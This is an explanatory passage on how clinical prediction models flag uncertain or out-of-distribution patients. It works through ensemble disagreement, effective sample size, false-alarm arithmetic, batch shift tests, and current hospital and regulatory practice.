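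Among the cancers from other organs, the value of a flag varied greatly with tumour type. The system gave low confidence to 238 of the 700 squamous cell cancers. If the dropout network was as accurate overall as the standard one, only about nine of those 238 predictions were wrong. The system gave low confidence to 998 of the 2,456 adenocarcinomas, and on the same assumption about half of those predictions were wrong. Dolezal and colleagues also tested the system on 4,015 tumours of neither type, for which any diagnosis it gave would be wrong. It gave low confidence to 78.5% of them and a confident wrong diagnosis to the other 862.

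Kompa and colleagues describe a rule that assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong prediction, 0 to a right one and α to a referral. Expected loss is lowest if a case is referred whenever its prediction has a chance of being wrong above α. Suppose the loss from a pathologist's extra time is a tenth of the loss from a wrong diagnosis. Referring the low-confidence adenocarcinomas is then clearly worthwhile, because about 51% of those predictions are wrong, but referring the low-confidence squamous cancers is not, because about 4% are wrong. The same confidence threshold produced both groups, so a hospital needs outcomes from its own flagged patients to tell whether referring them is worthwhile. Kompa and colleagues add that a system can refer a case and still display its prediction.

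Dropout did not help when one type of cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training slides. High-confidence predictions then had about the same AUROC as all predictions. This matters for mortality models because deaths are often about that rare.

More recently, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested flags based on dropout uncertainty in a network updated with quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 patient records. After each update, the study flagged later patients whose uncertainty was above the 95th percentile for the training patients. The unflagged patients had better predictions in every combination of training and test period, and their results barely changed over time. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors.

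This is encouraging evidence for a safety layer that needs no extra training, but it concerns wrong predictions more than unfamiliar patients. The score may have partly measured how close the predicted risk was to 50%, where predictions are wrong most often. Only a comparison among patients with similar predicted risks could rule this out.

### Five correct flags out of 54

When few patients are OOD, most of a good detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are OOD, and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary patients. The system will flag about 5% of the 980 ordinary patients, or 49 people. A better detector would catch more of the 20 OOD patients but would still flag just as many ordinary ones.

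If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detection AUROC fixes the distance d between the curves' centres, in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold, the 95th percentile, is 1.645 standard deviations above the ordinary patients' average, so the share of OOD patients above it is 1 − Φ(1.645 − d). An AUROC of 0.75 gives a d of 0.95, which puts 24% of OOD patients, or about five of the 20, above the threshold. The last column of the table shows the added burden of lowering the threshold enough to catch 16 of them.

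| Detection AUROC | OOD patients caught, with 49 false alarms | Share of flags that are correct | False alarms needed to catch 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 9% | 446 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 15% | 261 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 23% | 67 |

At an AUROC of 0.75, about what ensemble disagreement achieved when detecting newborns among adults, 49 of every 54 flagged patients are ordinary. Doctors who check a dozen flags and find nothing unusual are likely to stop checking. Doctors also learn little from the absence of a flag, because 15 of the 946 unflagged patients are OOD, which is 1.6% compared with 2.0% of all patients.

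The same detector's flags are correct much more often when unfamiliar patients are common. If a new disease accounts for 200 of the 1,000 admissions, the detector catches 49 of those patients and raises 40 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are correct. A hospital can therefore learn more from a sudden rise in the number of flags than from any single flag.

False alarms in this calculation can still be useful. An ordinary patient may have a high score because the records contain few similar people, and a doctor may want to know that the estimate is unstable.

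### Disagreement about ordinary patients

Ensembles can disagree widely even without a distribution shift. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 copies of a network, differing only in their random seeds, to predict death in hospital on MIMIC-III. The copies had similar AUROCs (mean 0.862, standard deviation 0.003), but for some patients their highest and lowest predictions differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

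A range across 200 networks is wider than one across five. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a range of 57.5 points across 200 networks implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, and five of the networks would typically show a range of about 24 points, which is still enough to change a decision. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths, and compared the resulting yes-or-no predictions. The networks agreed about some patients and disagreed about others. If a hospital had trained only one of the networks, the random seed would have determined whether some patients were given a warning.

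The seed also affected groups of patients. Networks that predicted deaths better among men tended to predict them worse among women (correlation −0.44). The spread rose steadily with age, as did mortality, which fits the earlier finding that the standard deviation depends partly on predicted risk. Average risk did not fully determine the spread, though, and the standard deviations differed from patient to patient.

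Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, treat this kind of variation as instability, meaning how much a patient's estimated risk would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. Instability is greater when the sample is small, the developers consider many possible predictors, or the predictors explain little of the outcome. In their simulations with small samples, one person's estimated risk could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Changing only the random seed does not reveal this variation, so an ensemble has to use resampled data to measure it.

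Doctors can use the range directly when a treatment depends on a risk threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 59% according to the CRASH calculator, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%. The whole interval indicates a high risk, so the uncertainty should not change the decision. An interval from 8% to 89% would give the doctor almost no information. If a clinic treats everyone with a risk of at least 5%, and 40% of a patient's plausible risks are above that threshold, Riley and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty could justify gathering more information before treating.

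Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express the same instability as a number of similar patients, and extend the earlier formula, p(1 − p) / s², to machine-learning models. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the model, then use its predicted risks to draw a made-up outcome for each training patient.
2. Refit the model to these made-up outcomes.
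3. Repeat this 200 times and save every refitted model.
4. Run all 200 models on a new patient and use the variance of their predictions as s².

Five types of model were fitted to 23,034 American heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. On patients from other countries, all five had a task AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83. The models' effective sample sizes for the American patients were very different.

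| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

At a predicted risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 2,532 corresponds to a 95% range of about 6% to 8%. With 193, the median for the neural network, the range is about 3% to 11%. Both figures come from the same patients, so a small effective sample size can reflect a flexible model as much as an unusual patient. Comparing a patient's effective sample size with those of other patients from the same model removes this effect. The highest value, 63,125, exceeds the number of patients in the data because the measure is unreliable at very low predicted risks.

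Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people with a similar age, sex and disease stage. This is easier to understand than a standard deviation, but patients may ask who counts as similar. If a model uses only age and other illnesses, for example, a patient might reasonably ask whether any of those people were women.

### Testing a whole batch of patients

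A score that is useless for one patient can still detect a change across many. Suppose a hospital's patients shift so that their scores rise by 0.18 standard deviations on average, which corresponds to a detection AUROC of only 0.55. The average score of 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the rise is more than five standard errors. Scores can also fall, because a network may become more confident about patients from another hospital, as the one trained on MIMIC-IV did with eICU patients. Such a network fails as a single-patient detector, but a two-sided test would still detect the fall in its average score.

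Batch tests can miss a small number of OOD patients. If 20 of 1,000 patients are OOD and the detector has an AUROC of 0.75, the average score rises by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than its standard error. Flagging patients individually would still catch five of the 20.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested for shifts in batches of retinal photographs, drawn from 130,486 images taken in a Californian screening programme. They focused mainly on subgroup shifts, in which a clinic starts to see mostly one kind of patient from the original mix. Each new image resembles some of the training data, so no single image is OOD and an ordinary detector has nothing to flag. Such shifts can still do harm. Their network for diabetic eye disease caught 79% of the cases that needed referral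 in one ethnic group and only 50% in another.

The paper's best method trains a second network to tell the clinic's new images from the original ones, then tests on other images whether that network does better than chance. The method needs no diagnoses for these images. The table shows how often it detected four simulated shifts after training on 1,000 images.

| New patients or images | Batch of 10 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 |
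|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Only images of the lowest acceptable quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

Koch and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so the results for women are no better than chance. With 30,000 training images and a batch of 500, the detection rate for that shift rose to 79%. Detecting a subtle change can therefore require a large screening programme, and a small ICU might need months to collect enough patients to detect even an obvious one.

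Koch and colleagues also tried a simpler test that compares the original network's predictions on old and new images, without an additional network. It detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases as reliably as the best method, even in batches of 100, but was weaker on most other shifts. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its ensemble's standard deviations. They did not try this, and it would miss shifts that leave the networks' outputs unchanged.

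Hospitals that test regularly also have to allow for repeated false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production. A control chart plots a summary figure over time, such as the weekly share of flagged patients, between limits that mark its normal range. Statisticians can set the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while still detecting important changes quickly.

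An alarm from a batch test indicates that the patients or images have changed, but the model may still work. Koch and colleagues recommend investigating the cause and its consequences before acting. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, suggests tracking predicted risks, confidence and input measurements until outcomes are known, then checking performance on newly collected patient data. It also recommends doing this separately for subgroups, because a stable average can hide a decline in one of them.

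### What hospitals and regulators do now

Few systems in use show anything like an ensemble's disagreement. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues) reviewed 130 papers, published up to March 2024, on systems that clinicians had used or that anyone could access. In 68 systems, the only expression of uncertainty was a plain probability. A handful added confidence intervals, and almost none showed that different modelling choices would have given a different number. Only 12 of the systems used neural networks, while 38 used logistic regression or a close relative, so most developers would need resampled versions of their model instead of a deep ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that measuring uncertainty is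 not yet common practice in clinical applications.

Gray and colleagues also found that even a plain probability can be unclear. One system for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, gives unexplained results such as 31%. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, or that the patient stops breathing on 31% of nights. The message "high uncertainty" is at least as ambiguous, because it could refer to a risk near 50%, disagreement between models or an unusual record. A more accurate message for an ensemble would be that equally good models give this patient risks between 4% and 31%. Doctors can compare that range with their treatment threshold without knowing how the score works.

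Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, who generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A representative of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone and soft-tissue cancer, recalled hearing that a patient had a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure was. The representative accepted that some families would not want to know, especially if only one treatment was available. Riley and colleagues recommend that developers always quantify the uncertainty, but they leave it to doctors to decide when to discuss it.

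It is harder to say whether flags improve doctors' decisions. The developers of only one system that Gray and colleagues reviewed had tested whether an explicit "unsure" answer reduced the number of missed cases. Bernhardt and colleagues cite proposals for breast screening and ECG triage in which the computer handles only cases with high-confidence predictions. They also cite research on skin cancer in which wrong predictions misled even experts, so showing a doubtful prediction could do harm even with a warning next to it. The benefit of flags depends on what doctors decide about the flagged cases as well as on accuracy in the unflagged ones, so a trial would have to compare the decisions of doctors who see the flags with those of doctors who see only the predictions.

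The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor the safety and performance of their products after sale, and batch tests provide this kind of monitoring. Manufacturers must also inform the authorities if they decide that a problem needs correcting. Koch and colleagues describe how a manufacturer could build batch tests into this process, although the articles of the regulation they discuss concern the product as a whole, not warnings about single patients. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed principles for good machine-learning practice and plans for managing changes to devices already on the market.

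Reporting rules do not fully cover these duties. Thomassen and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for publishing prediction models, mentions uncertainty in individual predictions, but Gray and colleagues find that such guidelines do not consistently address how a system should present it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* reports that MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, collects only adverse events, so hospitals currently cannot use it to report a change in the patients who use a device.
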